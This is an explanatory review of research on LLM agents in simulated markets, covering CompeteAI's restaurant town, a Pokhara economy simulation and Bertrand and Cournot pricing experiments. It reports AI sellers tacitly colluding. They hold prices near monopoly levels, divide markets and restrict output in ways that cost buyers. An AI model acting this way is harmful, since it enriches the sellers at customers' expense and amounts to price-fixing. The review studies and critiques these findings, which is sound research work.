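Gemp and colleagues leave collusion for future work. Collusion could do a lot of damage here, because two rivals that agreed to bid almost nothing would affect their suppliers the same way a lone buyer would.

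### How a cartel can pass a test of cooperation

Studying competition also adds a check on what counts as good behaviour. A test that rewarded joint profit would favour high prices at both kettle shops without measuring what their customers lose.

To include the customers, suppose a kettle costs the shop 20 dollars, each shop pays 60 dollars a day in rent, and the low and high prices are 30 and 40 dollars. Together the shops sell 22 kettles a day at the low price and 16 at the high price. Each shop's daily profit is then the same as before, 11 × 10 − 60 = 50 dollars at the low price and 8 × 20 − 60 = 100 dollars at the high price.

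Sixteen customers buy a kettle at either price, and each now pays 10 dollars more. The other six would pay at most 35 dollars, so they don't buy one at the higher price. Each of them loses 5 dollars, the difference between what a kettle is worth to them and the lower price.

| Group | Change per day when both shops raise their prices |
|---|---|
| Two shops | +100 dollars |
| Sixteen customers who still buy | −160 dollars |
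| Six customers who stop buying | −30 dollars |
| **Everyone together** | **−90 dollars** |

Most of the customers' loss is money that goes to the shops. The 90 dollars that nobody gets come from the six unsold kettles, each worth 15 dollars more to a customer than it cost the shop.

At least one existing benchmark has this problem. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests LLMs on four games in which self-interest leaves all the players worse off than cooperation would. In one of them, the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5 dollars. If both choose 5, each earns 5. A seller who undercuts to 4 earns 6 and leaves the other with 2. The sellers have the same incentive to undercut at 4 and at 3, so rational sellers end up at 2. The benchmark rescales payoffs so that the score is 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates fully. Two sellers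 who keep their prices at 5 therefore score 1. The buyers have no payoffs in the game, so their losses don't affect the score.

Tewolde and colleagues also tested ways to encourage cooperation. The most effective was to let players sign contracts that set payments between them based on what each one does. These contracts raised the average score over the four games from 0.07 to 0.80. In the sellers' game, a contract that rewards high prices is a price-fixing agreement.

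The benchmark is still useful. Its other games, such as one about contributing to a shared fund, have no obvious victim outside the group, and a high score shows that a model can find and keep to a deal that benefits the players. In their impact statement, Tewolde and colleagues also warn about collusion.

An obvious improvement is to give outsiders payoffs and report them separately. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) does something similar in two games, measuring how an alliance affects its members and the other players. Like Fish and colleagues, it defines collusion by its results, here the players' payoffs. Scoring only competitive behaviour would be no better than scoring only cooperation, because two shops that drove each other out of business could get a perfect score even though their customers would have nowhere to buy from.

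Dafoe and colleagues list other kinds of cooperation that hurt outsiders, such as criminals using online reputation systems to trade with each other and students sharing answers in an exam. They still hypothesize that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate usually do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that will often be smaller.

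In the kettle example, the shops gain 100 dollars and their customers lose 190, so the side effect is larger. But the customers in the example can't cooperate. If they also had capable agents, their agents might buy in bulk together or find a third shop. The hypothesis is most plausible where both sides of a market get better agents, and least plausible where sellers get good agents first.

### Whether competitive research does harm

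Some people may object that putting AI agents in competition at all is unwise, because they could learn to behave badly. Hammond and colleagues think that evolution may have made people vengeful, aggressive and dishonest partly because such traits helped in conflicts, and that training could give AI systems the same traits. The danger is greatest when developers select agents by how well they do relative to others, since an agent then benefits when others do worse. Anderson expects competitive training to encourage exploitation and attempts to gain power over other agents.

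Keeping competition out of training also has a drawback. Dafoe and colleagues point out that rivalry between groups has been one of the greatest drivers of cooperation within them, so competition may be a good way to teach agents to work together. The same training could also make agents better at threats and deception. Dafoe and colleagues hope that these gains would largely cancel out, as when two chess players both improve, but that would not help a person whose assistant is weaker than the one it has to deal with.

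The main reply to the objection is that agents with different owners will meet anyway. Tomašev and colleagues expect a large economy of AI agents, closely connected to the human one, to emerge by default. They think it could be kept partly separate, but only if many companies and governments acted together, because no single one controls how connected it is. So a laboratory could not keep its agents from meeting rivals by giving up research on competition. Making every agent faithful to its owner would not be enough either, because, as Hammond and colleagues note, agents that serve their owners well can still come into conflict if the owners' interests diverge.

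Owners also have reasons to make their agents tough. Hadfield and Koh draw on the old idea that people can do better by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than they are. Suppose a seller would accept 60 dollars for a bicycle and a buyer would pay 100, so a sale would create 40 dollars of value for them to share. If only the seller's agent refuses to settle for less than 30 of those 40 dollars, the seller does well. If both agents have this instruction, no price satisfies both and the 40 dollars are lost. AI makes this outcome more likely because an owner can choose an agent's preferences much more freely than a human negotiator's.

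The reply is a good argument for testing agents against rivals, but a weaker one for training them to win. Testing doesn't change the model, but it carries some risk, because developers can reuse a test environment for training and published accounts of bad behaviour can end up in training data. To justify training, one must also argue that agents without it would be too easy to exploit. Anderson takes that possibility seriously and wants agents that rivals can't exploit but that also avoid needless conflict. Anderson admits that nobody yet knows how to balance the two.

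## Restaurants competing for customers in a simulated town

*CompeteAI*, by Zhao and colleagues, simulates a town with two restaurants and 50 customers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, plays all of them, and each run lasts 15 days. The first version, from 2023, had 14 customers.

The town follows a general framework that Zhao and colleagues also intended for other contests, such as elections. Competitors offer something to judges, who choose between them and give feedback, and both competitors and judges adjust before the next round. Constraints keep the contest fair and make the choice matter. A voter, for example, has only one vote. Customers in the town can't cook and must eat exactly one meal a day at one of the two restaurants. Each restaurant pays for its premises every day and has no reserves beyond its starting fund.

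These constraints fix demand at 50 meals a day, so every customer that one restaurant gains is one that the other loses. But both could earn more if they both raised their prices, because the customers would still have to eat at one of them. This makes it a mixed-motive game, like that of the kettle shops, although the restaurants can't send each other messages.

### A day in the town

Each morning, the program sends each restaurant's manager a record of the restaurant's income, expenses, customer numbers and customer comments. Zhao and colleagues also show each manager the rival's menu and how many customers the rival had. The manager writes an analysis and a plan. The program then takes the manager through the restaurant's name, menu, chef and advertisement, one at a time. At each step the manager can make changes, such as adding a dish or adjusting the chef's salary, by replying in a set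 format.

Zhao and colleagues write in the documentation for their code that they scripted the day so tightly because managers that received the task list only at the beginning couldn't complete the tasks. The managers needed a new prompt before each one.

Each customer has an income, a favourite kind of food and sometimes a dietary restriction. Katie, for example, is very poor and likes vegan dishes, while Rachel is affluent, likes gourmet food and can't have dairy. A customer sees each restaurant's average score, advertisement, menu and last ten comments, then chooses a restaurant and some dishes and gives a reason. In some runs everyone eats alone, while in others many customers belong to families, couples or groups of friends or colleagues, who discuss the choice and eat together.

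Since nobody in the town can taste anything, a formula decides how good each dish is:

s = 0.5(c/p) + 0.5(f/5000),

where c is what the dish costs to make, p is its price and f is the chef's salary. If a dish costs 6 dollars to make and sells for 12, and the chef earns 4,000, its score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. The customer learns this score and that 1 is excellent, then writes a rating and a comment. The prompt includes an instruction not to give only praise. The manager and future customers can read the comment the next day.

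This formula is an odd measure of quality, as a few changes to the example show:

| Change | Cost | Price | Chef's salary | Score | Profit per dish before salary and rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 6 | 12 | 4,000 | 0.65 | 6 |
| **Lower price** | 6 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.70 | 4 |
| **Better ingredients** | 8 | 12 | 4,000 | 0.73 | 4 |
| **Better ingredients, price raised in proportion** | 8 | 16 | 4,000 | 0.65 | 8 |
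| **Better-paid chef** | 6 | 12 | 5,000 | 0.75 | 6 |

Cutting a dish's price counts as improving its quality, and better ingredients don't improve it if the price rises in proportion. Paying the chef more improves every dish and costs the same however many customers come, which favours the larger restaurant. An extra 1,000 dollars of salary comes to 25 dollars per customer for a restaurant with 40 customers, but 100 dollars for one with 10.

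### Copying the rival and standing out

In one run, the first restaurant added dishes with local ingredients on day 2 to appeal to health-conscious customers, and it did well over the next two days. On day 4 the second restaurant updated some of its dishes to feature local ingredients, and on day 5 it added a "Stars & Stripes Fusion Bowl". The first restaurant then added an "American Fusion Bowl".

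The managers' written plans show that some of this copying was deliberate. One manager noted that its rival offered French wine and café au lait, and proposed adding French wine and coffee to its own menu. Zhao and colleagues found both imitation and differentiation in every run, which isn't surprising, since the managers saw their rival's menu every morning and revised their own over 15 days.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how similar the two menus were. The average similarity across all runs stayed at about 36% from the first day to the last. They interpret this as a balance between imitation, which makes the menus more alike, and differentiation, which makes them less alike.

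However, two restaurants that ignored each other might also have menus that stayed 36% alike, because the same model wrote both. Comparing menus from different runs would help test this, since restaurants in different runs can't copy each other. If those menus were also about 36% alike, rivalry would not be needed to explain the figure.

The 2023 version also reported that the restaurants' prices converged, but the table of findings in the final paper doesn't include this result. Similar prices are weak evidence of competition, since the members of a cartel also tend to charge similar prices.

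### The early leader's advantage

In another example, most customers chose the first restaurant on day 1, partly because it was affordable and had a varied menu. Its average customer score was 7.2, and its rival's was 6.0. The next day's customers saw the higher score and better comments, so more of them chose the first restaurant. It also received more feedback, which helped its manager decide what to change. The rival's manager made changes too, but few customers were there to notice. Zhao and colleagues call this a Matthew effect. The term, which refers to a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, describes advantages that build on themselves.

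The researchers counted a run as "winner-take-all" if one restaurant had more than 80% of the customers from day six to the end. This happened in 6 of the 9 runs with single customers (66.7%) and in 1 of the 6 runs with groups (16.7%). They concluded that groups weaken the leader's advantage because they are more eager to try something new.

The difference could be due to chance. There are 6,435 ways to distribute seven takeovers among 15 runs, and 765 of them give a split at least as unlikely as the one that occurred. That fraction, about 0.12, is the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, and researchers usually want a value below 0.05. An experiment this small would miss many real effects, so groups may well matter, but these runs don't establish it.

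The reasons that customers gave for their choices are more informative, though a model's stated reason need not be what caused its choice. Zhao and colleagues report these averages:

| Reason for choosing a restaurant | Single customers | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Core needs** | 37.0% | 27.6% |
| **Reputation** | 29.4% | 10.7% |
| **Signature dish** | 18.1% | 22.4% |
| **Exploring something new** | 7.2% | 14.9% |
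| **Brand loyalty** | 4.6% | 16.9% |
| **Affordability** | 3.6% | 7.5% |

Groups cited reputation less often than single customers did, and novelty more often. But they also cited brand loyalty more often, which should help whichever restaurant is ahead. Reputation and loyalty together make up 34% of single customers' reasons and 28% of groups' reasons, a much smaller difference than for reputation alone.

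It is also unclear how much of the leader's success was a Matthew effect. The first restaurant's dishes were better on day 1, so customers may have kept choosing it because its food was better. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving both restaurants the same menu and chef and adding a few invented good reviews to one.

Fifty copies of GPT-4 also vary less than 50 people would, even when their prompts give them different tastes and incomes. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that LLMs tend to give high-probability responses, which makes it hard to simulate the diversity of human behaviour. If nearly all the customers react the same way when one restaurant scores 7.2 and the other 6.0, one restaurant will dominate more often than it would with human customers.

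### Whether competition improved the food

Zhao and colleagues report that dishes improved in 86.67% of runs (13 of 15), and they call competition the key factor. A run counts as an improvement if the average dish score rose at one or both restaurants, which could easily happen by chance. If each restaurant's score were as likely to fall as to rise, at least one would rise in 75% of runs, and 13 or more of the 15 runs would count about 24% of the time.

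The size of the improvement is better evidence. Between day 1 and day 15, average dish scores rose by 0.26 at the first restaurant and 0.22 at the second, so the food did get better by the formula's standard. But a manager could raise its scores by 0.26 just by paying the chef $2,600 more (0.5 × 2,600/5,000 = 0.26). It might do this as soon as it had the money, whether or not it had a rival.

Measuring the effect of competition would require running the town with a single restaurant, and neither the paper nor its appendix reports such a run. A lone restaurant would keep all 50 customers whatever it served, so an owner interested only in profit would have no reason to spend more on food. An LLM manager might spend more anyway, because it would still read complaints every day and receive prompts about its menu and chef. If the food improved just as much without a rival, the feedback and prompts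 would explain the improvement.

Zhao and colleagues support their conclusion by citing one restaurant's plan to raise the prices of popular dishes to pay for better ingredients, while keeping the ratio of costs to prices reasonable. If cost and price rise in proportion, the dish's score stays the same and the restaurant earns more on each sale, so a restaurant with no competition could have chosen the same plan.

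### Textbook behaviour

Zhao and colleagues match each of their findings to a theory from economics or sociology. They present this as a strength of the simulation, but they also suspect that GPT-4 had memorised popular theories and examples from its training text and that the prompts led it to reproduce them. The managers studied competitors, found a selling point and listened to customers, all of which is common advice in business textbooks.

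A match with theory is weak evidence if the model learned the theory in training, but many researchers rely on it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) lists such a match among the common arguments that an LLM is a good stand-in for people, and notes that LLMs often fit the theories better than people do.

Cui and colleagues tested whether LLMs could reproduce the results of 156 studies in psychology and management. LLMs reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects that the original studies had found in people. But that figure alone makes the simulations look much more reliable than they are, because LLMs also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, depending on the model.

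Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) are more optimistic about what models learn from their training text. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, they argue that training turns LLMs into implicit models of people, which economists can give budgets and preferences and then observe. In several classic experiments, their simulated subjects behaved much as the human ones had. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) credits Horton with showing that these patterns persist when the experiments are changed, so the models aren't just repeating published results.

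That does more to address the worry that a model has memorised results than the worry that it has memorised theory. A student who has learned that demand falls when prices rise can apply the rule to any product, including one that no experiment has used. To find out whether a model is simulating people or applying textbook theory, researchers need situations in which people depart from the theory.

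Asset markets are one such situation, because human traders in laboratory experiments often push prices far above what an asset is worth. The same paper on prediction markets cites a study in which LLM traders kept prices close to the asset's fundamental value and produced much weaker bubbles. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 LLMs in asset markets and found that their behaviour varied widely. Some models came closer to human results than to the textbook assumption of rational expectations. Zhao and colleagues compared their simulated restaurants with theories but not with data from real restaurants, so nobody knows where the GPT-4 restaurant managers would fall in that range.

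### A town of 100 agents

The results of a later simulation did not match textbook economics. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, recreated Lakeside, a district of the Nepali city of Pokhara, with 762 businesses and 3,981 priced menu items. Its 100 agents work shifts and buy food, and some own a business and can change its prices and wages. Each agent chooses among 19 kinds of action rather than following a list of tasks. The program tracks every rupee that moves through the town.

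They compared runs of two simulated weeks in which tourists arrived at different rates. Between the lowest rate and the highest, arrivals rose twelvefold:

| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tourist spending (rupees)** | 87,639 | 1,133,633 | 12.9 |
| **Business revenue (rupees)** | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| **Businesses with any sales** | 304 | 458 | 1.5 |
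| **Revenue per active business (rupees)** | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| **Wages paid (rupees)** | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| **Menu items with a changed price** | 0.27% | 0.32% | |

Wages hardly moved in the simulated town, and the small difference is well within what chance would produce. As a share of revenue, they fell from 90% to 20%. Only about a dozen of the 3,981 prices changed in a typical run. In a textbook tourist town, busy businesses raise their prices and compete for staff, which pushes up wages.

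Even the rise in revenue came almost entirely from higher tourist spending, not from the agents' decisions. Excluding tourist spending, revenue was about 202,000 rupees at the low rate and 203,000 at the high rate.

The immediate reason prices stayed frozen is that owners hardly ever used the action that changes them. It was used about 18 times in a run of roughly 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge building some of this stickiness into the menus, and they have not separated its effect from that of the agents' own inaction. They suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, to see whether more of the money reaches workers, but they haven't tried it.

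Zhao and colleagues gave their managers a similar reminder every day. Their program showed them the menu and asked for changes, and the menus kept changing. The Pokhara simulation made no such request, and prices there did not change. Both towns are competitive settings, but only the one with daily prompts produced much competitive behaviour. The simulations also differ in many other ways, including the models, so the prompts may not fully explain the difference. Adding a daily pricing prompt to the Pokhara simulation would be a simple test.

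Regmi and colleagues also gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each. After 311 simulated hours, these agents still had 96.7% of the extra money. They had spent an average of 2,096 rupees on purchases since the grant, compared with 1,896 for the other agents. The 200-rupee difference is 4% of the grant and is not statistically significant. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

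Some of that gap may come from the simulation's design. The human estimates generally cover months, while the agents had less than two weeks. The agents also had fewer ways to spend extra money than a person, who might buy a phone or repair a roof. The economic actions that Regmi and colleagues list are buying food, setting prices, working shifts and paying other agents.

The town's results are also a reason to be careful about the takeovers in *CompeteAI*. After two simulated weeks, the agents' wealth ranking was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.964. The average correlation was 0.832 in four runs of 12 weeks, and the correlation was 0.752 in a single run of 26 weeks. A ranking that seems permanent after two weeks may be changing slowly. Zhao and colleagues stopped after 15 days, so they can't tell whether a restaurant with 80% of the customers would have kept them.

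### Learning about people and about agents

Simulations like these can help researchers decide what to study in people. The restaurant town suggests, for instance, that groups pay less attention to ratings than people who eat alone, which researchers could check with real diners at modest cost. Hullman and colleagues consider LLMs useful for such exploration, but they don't think a good match with human behavior in one setting justifies replacing people with LLMs in another, because the models' errors may be systematic.

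For firmer conclusions they recommend statistical calibration, which uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. In its simplest form,

corrected average = average of all simulated answers + average of (human answer − simulated answer),

where the last average covers only the people who took part. Suppose that 1,000 simulated diners would spend 20 dollars on average. Researchers then ask 100 real diners, who would spend 16 dollars, while the model's predictions for those same people average 19. The correction is −3 dollars, and the corrected estimate is 17.

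This works for separate answers to a survey, but is harder to apply to a market. Hullman and colleagues assume that observations are independent, but the customers in the restaurant town read each other's comments, so an error in the first day's choices affects the second day's scores, and so on for two weeks.

Even when a simulation's totals are realistic, its individual agents may not be. *Do LLM Agents Really Mimic Humans?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that economic simulations usually aim to reproduce large-scale patterns and neglect the decisions behind them. The paper compared LLM agents' answers with those from a survey of consumers' expectations, and found that the agents responded too weakly to trends and gave answers that were too similar. The models may also have seen some of the survey data in training.

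How closely a simulation matches reality can depend on how researchers build the agents. Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagining Agent-based Modeling with Large Language Model Agents via Shachi*, simulated an American tariff shock and found that the simulated market behaved like real ones only when the agents had a suitable combination of memory and tools. In the Pokhara town, by contrast, removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, though Regmi and colleagues compared only six pairs of runs. Researchers who choose a set-up because it reproduces a known outcome still have to test it on an event whose outcome they don't know.

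*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) is more hopeful about the field, but holds that only rigorous empirical tests can show whether the promise is real.

Researchers who want to know how LLM agents run businesses need the agent in a real shop to act like the one in the experiment, even if neither resembles a person. But results vary between models. When Regmi and colleagues replaced their main model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b, median wealth fell by 23%, and the share of agents that moved between wealth groups rose by 62%. Each change went in the same direction in all nine pairs of runs. The second model also failed more than twice as often when it tried to use the economic tools, so some of the difference may come from those failures rather than a different approach to business. Both models are small by the standards of 2026, and the GPT-4 version in *CompeteAI*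 dates from June 2023, so current models may behave quite differently in either town.

An agent may also behave differently in a simulation than in a real business. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) warns that LLMs may recognise that they are in an experiment and adapt their answers. A town with two restaurants, where customers can't cook and every meal comes with a score, is easy to recognise as an experiment.

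## Pricing experiments with rival sellers

Pricing experiments use simple markets, with a few sellers and a formula for demand. The experimenter can calculate the competitive price and the price a monopolist would charge, then see where the agents' prices fall between them. In a simulated town, too many things interact for anyone to calculate what prices should be.

Most of these experiments use one of two classic games. In the Bertrand game, each firm sets a price and buyers decide how much to buy from each firm. In the Cournot game, each firm decides how much to produce, and total production determines a single market price. The kettle shops are playing a Bertrand game, while the Cournot game suits commodities such as crude oil.

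### How a high price can last

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10 dollars. They choose whole-dollar prices up to 20 dollars, and 100 customers each buy one unit from the cheaper seller. If the prices are equal, the customers split evenly.

| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Both charge 20** | 500 | 500 |
| **A charges 19, B charges 20** | 900 | 0 |
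| **Both charge 11** | 50 | 50 |

In a single round, each seller wants to be one dollar cheaper than the other, and this continues until prices are close to cost. At 11 dollars each, a cut to 10 would leave no profit and a rise would lose every buyer, so neither seller moves. (Prices of 10 or 12 each are also equilibria, since a seller that moves alone gains nothing.)

Now suppose the sellers meet every round, and B will charge 20 until A undercuts, then 11 for ever. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a dollar earned next round is worth today. It is below 1 if A is impatient or if the market might close. If A keeps its price at 20, it earns

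500 + 500δ + 500δ² + … = 500/(1 − δ).

If A undercuts, it earns 900 once and 50 in every later round, which is worth 900 + 50δ/(1 − δ). The high price is at least as good when

500 ≥ 900(1 − δ) + 50δ, or δ ≥ 400/850 ≈ 0.47.

A firm that changes its prices daily has a discount factor very close to 1, so impatience rarely stops it from keeping the high price. The high price is harder to keep with more sellers, because each earns a smaller share of the profit but could still take the same 900 dollars by undercutting the others. The same calculation gives a threshold discount factor of 0.65 for three sellers, 0.74 for four and 0.80 for five.

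This only shows that a price of 20 can last if each seller expects the other to respond in this way. Many lower prices could last for the same reason. The theory doesn't predict which price two sellers will reach, so researchers run experiments to find out.

Many of them use a gentler market in which the products differ a little, so a seller that charges slightly more keeps some of its buyers. In the most common version, each unit costs 1 dollar to make and seller i sells

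qᵢ = 100 · e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σⱼ e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25))

units at a price of pᵢ, where the sum covers all sellers and the 1 represents buying nothing. With two sellers, the single-round equilibrium price is 1.47, at which each sells about 47 units and earns about 22. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92, sell about 36 units of each product and earn about 34 on each. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues used this market to show that programs using Q-learning, an older trial-and-error method, could learn to keep prices high without communicating.

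### The first LLM sellers

Fish and colleagues ran the experiment that most later ones copy. They put two GPT-4 agents into this market for 300 rounds, with data from December 2023 and January 2024. Each round, each agent received the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written the round before. The notes mattered because the model keeps no memory between rounds. When a single GPT-4 agent ran a monopoly, it found the best price in all 12 runs with its notes but in only 6 of 12 without them.

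The agents worked under one of two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. One prompt repeated this point, while the other added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs with each prompt, prices generally ended above the equilibrium. They were clearly higher with the first prompt, and the sellers' profits came close to a monopolist's. The average price with the second prompt was 1.69.

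The extra sentence gave the agents no new information. When asked whether undercutting typically sells more, agents with the first prompt said yes 20 times out of 20. The sentence changed what the agents paid attention to, and agents whose prompt included it wrote more about undercutting and exploring in their notes.

Fish and colleagues suspected that fear of a price war kept prices up. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mention a price war, but 221 of those are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the wording of the plans affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and erased its insights. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The plans therefore influence prices, but the effect is small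 compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and the monopoly price.

The agents also responded to each other. With the first prompt, a 10-cent cut by one seller predicted a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round. A punishment would also be a price cut, but this response is much milder than the permanent punishment in the worked example. The estimate comes from ordinary price movements in the runs, so it doesn't show how an agent would react to a deep cut.

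In February 2026, after two years of rapid progress in the models, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, and the result held. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit was 27.2, a little under halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

Rivals can also avoid competing by staying out of each other's markets. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested this in a Cournot game with two firms and two products. The price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total quantity. In the main version, each firm can make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and their strengths are opposite. The formulas give these results:

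| | Single-round equilibrium | Each firm makes only its cheaper product |
|---|---|---|
| **Price of each product** | 63.3 | 70 |
| **Quantity of each product** | 73.3 | 60 |
| **Profit per firm** | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| **Buyers' surplus per product** | 1,344 | 900 |

Buyers' surplus is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they paid. A firm that returned to its rival's market could earn an extra 200 that round by selling 20 units there. If the two firms then competed as before, the firm that returned would lose 356 in every later round.

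In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only seller of one product, and neither returned to the other's market. The buyers' surplus was 73% of its equilibrium level. The agents had no way to communicate and did not know how many rounds there would be.

Some of this specialisation is harmless, since it saves money when each firm makes the products it can produce cheaply. But GPT-4.1 agents also divided the market when the costs were 49 and 50, where specialising saves almost nothing. Lin and colleagues tested six models and found that many could divide the markets, but only a few also cut production enough to hurt buyers. A firm with a market to itself can still produce a lot, so experimenters have to measure market division and harm to buyers separately.

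### GPT-4 against its own copy

High prices might simply mean that the agents are bad at the game. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) checked this by giving the same model different opponents. In its market, each firm decides how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its costs. The agents see their own results and the market totals, but not the formulas behind them.

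GPT-4 first faced an opponent that always made the equilibrium choices. In all three runs it reached the equilibrium too, after 30 rounds on average. It did so again in all three runs against a program that calculated the best reply to the previous round. Against a copy of itself, it behaved quite differently. In nine runs of 300 rounds, the agents sometimes produced only half the equilibrium quantity. Average prices ranged from 110% to over 180% of the equilibrium price, and prices at times passed 200%, or double. (The abstract has "200% above", which would be triple.)

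Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the agents restricted production deliberately. They point out that the same agents were able to optimise, since they invested close to the best amount. They calculate that if both agents had switched to best replies at any moment, production would have returned to the equilibrium in about three steps.

This makes incompetence less likely, but it doesn't show that the cuts were planned. Two firms run by copies of the same model, with similar information, may often cut production in the same round. Each firm's profit would then rise, and each copy might attribute the rise to its own cut, even though cutting alone would have lost money. Testing this explanation would require forcing one firm to raise production and observing how the other responds.

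In a market with five unequal firms, all run by GPT-4, the four larger ones produced less than in equilibrium and prices rose by 12–32%. The smallest firm, with a 5% share, produced more than in equilibrium and earned over twice its equilibrium profit, because it could sell the extra output at the high price without lowering that price much.

Deshpande and Jacobson then replaced the largest firm's agent, and later the two largest firms' agents, with best-reply programs. Prices fell towards the equilibrium with one program and nearly reached it with two. Deshpande and Jacobson propose using such programs as a form of regulation. This would be hard to carry out because a best-reply program needs the formulas for demand and costs. The experimenters had written those formulas themselves, but a regulator would have to estimate them.

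### What a seller gets to see

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of why LLM sellers only sometimes keep prices high. Its main market is the all-or-nothing market from the worked example, but with different numbers. Two sellers, each with a cost of 0.10 and a price ceiling of 0.36, compete for 1,000 buyers, who all go to the cheaper seller. The sellers choose from 21 evenly spaced prices, of which the lowest three (0.100, 0.113 and 0.126) are equilibria.

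Bichler and colleagues began with seven standard learning programs, which adjust their prices by a fixed formula. Some of these learn only from what their chosen price earned. Others use the rival's price to work out what every alternative price would have earned. The researchers matched each program with every other and with a copy of itself, and 25 of the 28 pairings ended at competitive prices after ten million rounds.

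Pairs in which both programs took the rival's price into account reached low prices within 10,000 rounds. Pairs in which neither did needed a median of about 600,000. The clearest exception was UCB, a program that favours options it has tried too little to rule out. Prices stayed near the ceiling when UCB played its own copy, so high prices between copies are not limited to LLMs.

PPO also mostly ended at competitive prices, although it is built to maximise total reward over time. A long-term goal is therefore not enough to produce high prices.

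LLM sellers based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash could go either way, depending on their deployment:

| | Raw-history agent | Summary agents |
|---|---|---|
| **What the agent sees** | The last 100 rounds, including the rival's prices | A summary of its own sales and profit at each price |
| **What it returns** | One price | A probability for each of the 21 prices |
| **How often it decides** | Every round | Every 25 or 50 rounds |
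| **Share of the surplus that buyers keep when copies meet** | 15% | 95% |

The information the agents received clearly affected prices more than the form of their answers did. Bichler and colleagues tested both in the gentler market by changing one feature of the raw-history agent at a time. Asking for probabilities instead of a price left prices at the monopoly level, even though sellers that draw prices at random would seem unlikely to settle on a shared one. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the raw history with a summary each cut the rise above the competitive price by about half. Making both changes together lowered it further, and the complete summary design brought it down to 13% of the distance from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Each figure is an average of only five runs, which varied widely.

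The agents' notes suggest a reason. When agents saw a raw history and their rival's prices, 96–99% of their notes dealt with the rival, regardless of answer format. These notes were about holding a high price, avoiding a price war or returning to the old price after a bad spell. Some agents rejected a profitable price cut because it might lead the rival to charge less later, the same reasoning as in the worked example. When agents saw a summary and no rival prices, only 3–6% of their notes were about the rival.

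An agent that has only a table of its own results sees that some prices sold well and that higher ones often sold nothing. Bichler and colleagues imitated the version that decides every 25 rounds with a simple program. It gives each price a score,

score = recent profit at that price − b × (steps above the agent's usual price),

where b measures its caution about higher prices. It then mixes the prices that score well with those it has charged recently. There is no matching caution about lower prices, so the mix drifts downwards, and a copy on the other side of the market does the same. In 70 simulated games, the program's final price was off by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.033 to 0.074 for the alternatives. It explains nothing about the raw-history agents, and no comparable model of them exists yet.

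The price drop by the 50-round summary agent is better evidence than the one by the 25-round agent because of how the researchers chose the two. They chose the 25-round version partly because it came close to equilibrium against its own copy in earlier tests, so its competitive prices are not very surprising. They chose the 50-round version mainly for high profits and prices, after dropping the candidates that learned worst, but its prices also fell.

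A seller might want an LLM even if it doesn't raise prices. Over 2,000 rounds against four of the standard programs, the 25-round agent took 71–72% of the combined profit by undercutting them while they were still exploring. The raw-history agent did less well against programs that used its prices. One of them kept its price a step or two below the agent's and took 71% of the profit.

The raw-history agent also competed against a simple program that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a round without sales. From the third round on, the agent matched the program's price. Each tie split the buyers, so the program made a sale and raised its price, and the agent did the same. Both prices reached the ceiling in round 21 and stayed there.

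### Markets with different sellers

Real competitors are unlikely to use identical agents. Bichler and colleagues paired a raw-history agent with a summary agent that decided every round. When both could see the other's prices, the raw-history agent stayed at the ceiling of 0.36. The summary agent matched it two-thirds of the time and charged one step less in the other rounds, which gave it 66% of the profit. When the summary agent could not see its rival's prices, its share of the profit rose to 71%. Prices cycled repeatedly and the average fell to 0.26, which helped buyers but left the market far from competitive.

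Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest", in which one seller holds up the price and another sells just below it. In three-seller markets that mixed the two designs, prices fell to or near the competitive level. A market of three raw-history agents averaged 0.26, and a market of four settled at the ceiling. Each of these mixed and larger markets was run only once, so the results show what can happen but not how often.

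In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ten markets of each kind with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Patient agents had to value future profits, while short-sighted agents had to value only profits from the current round.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Two patient agents** | 1.80 | 22% |
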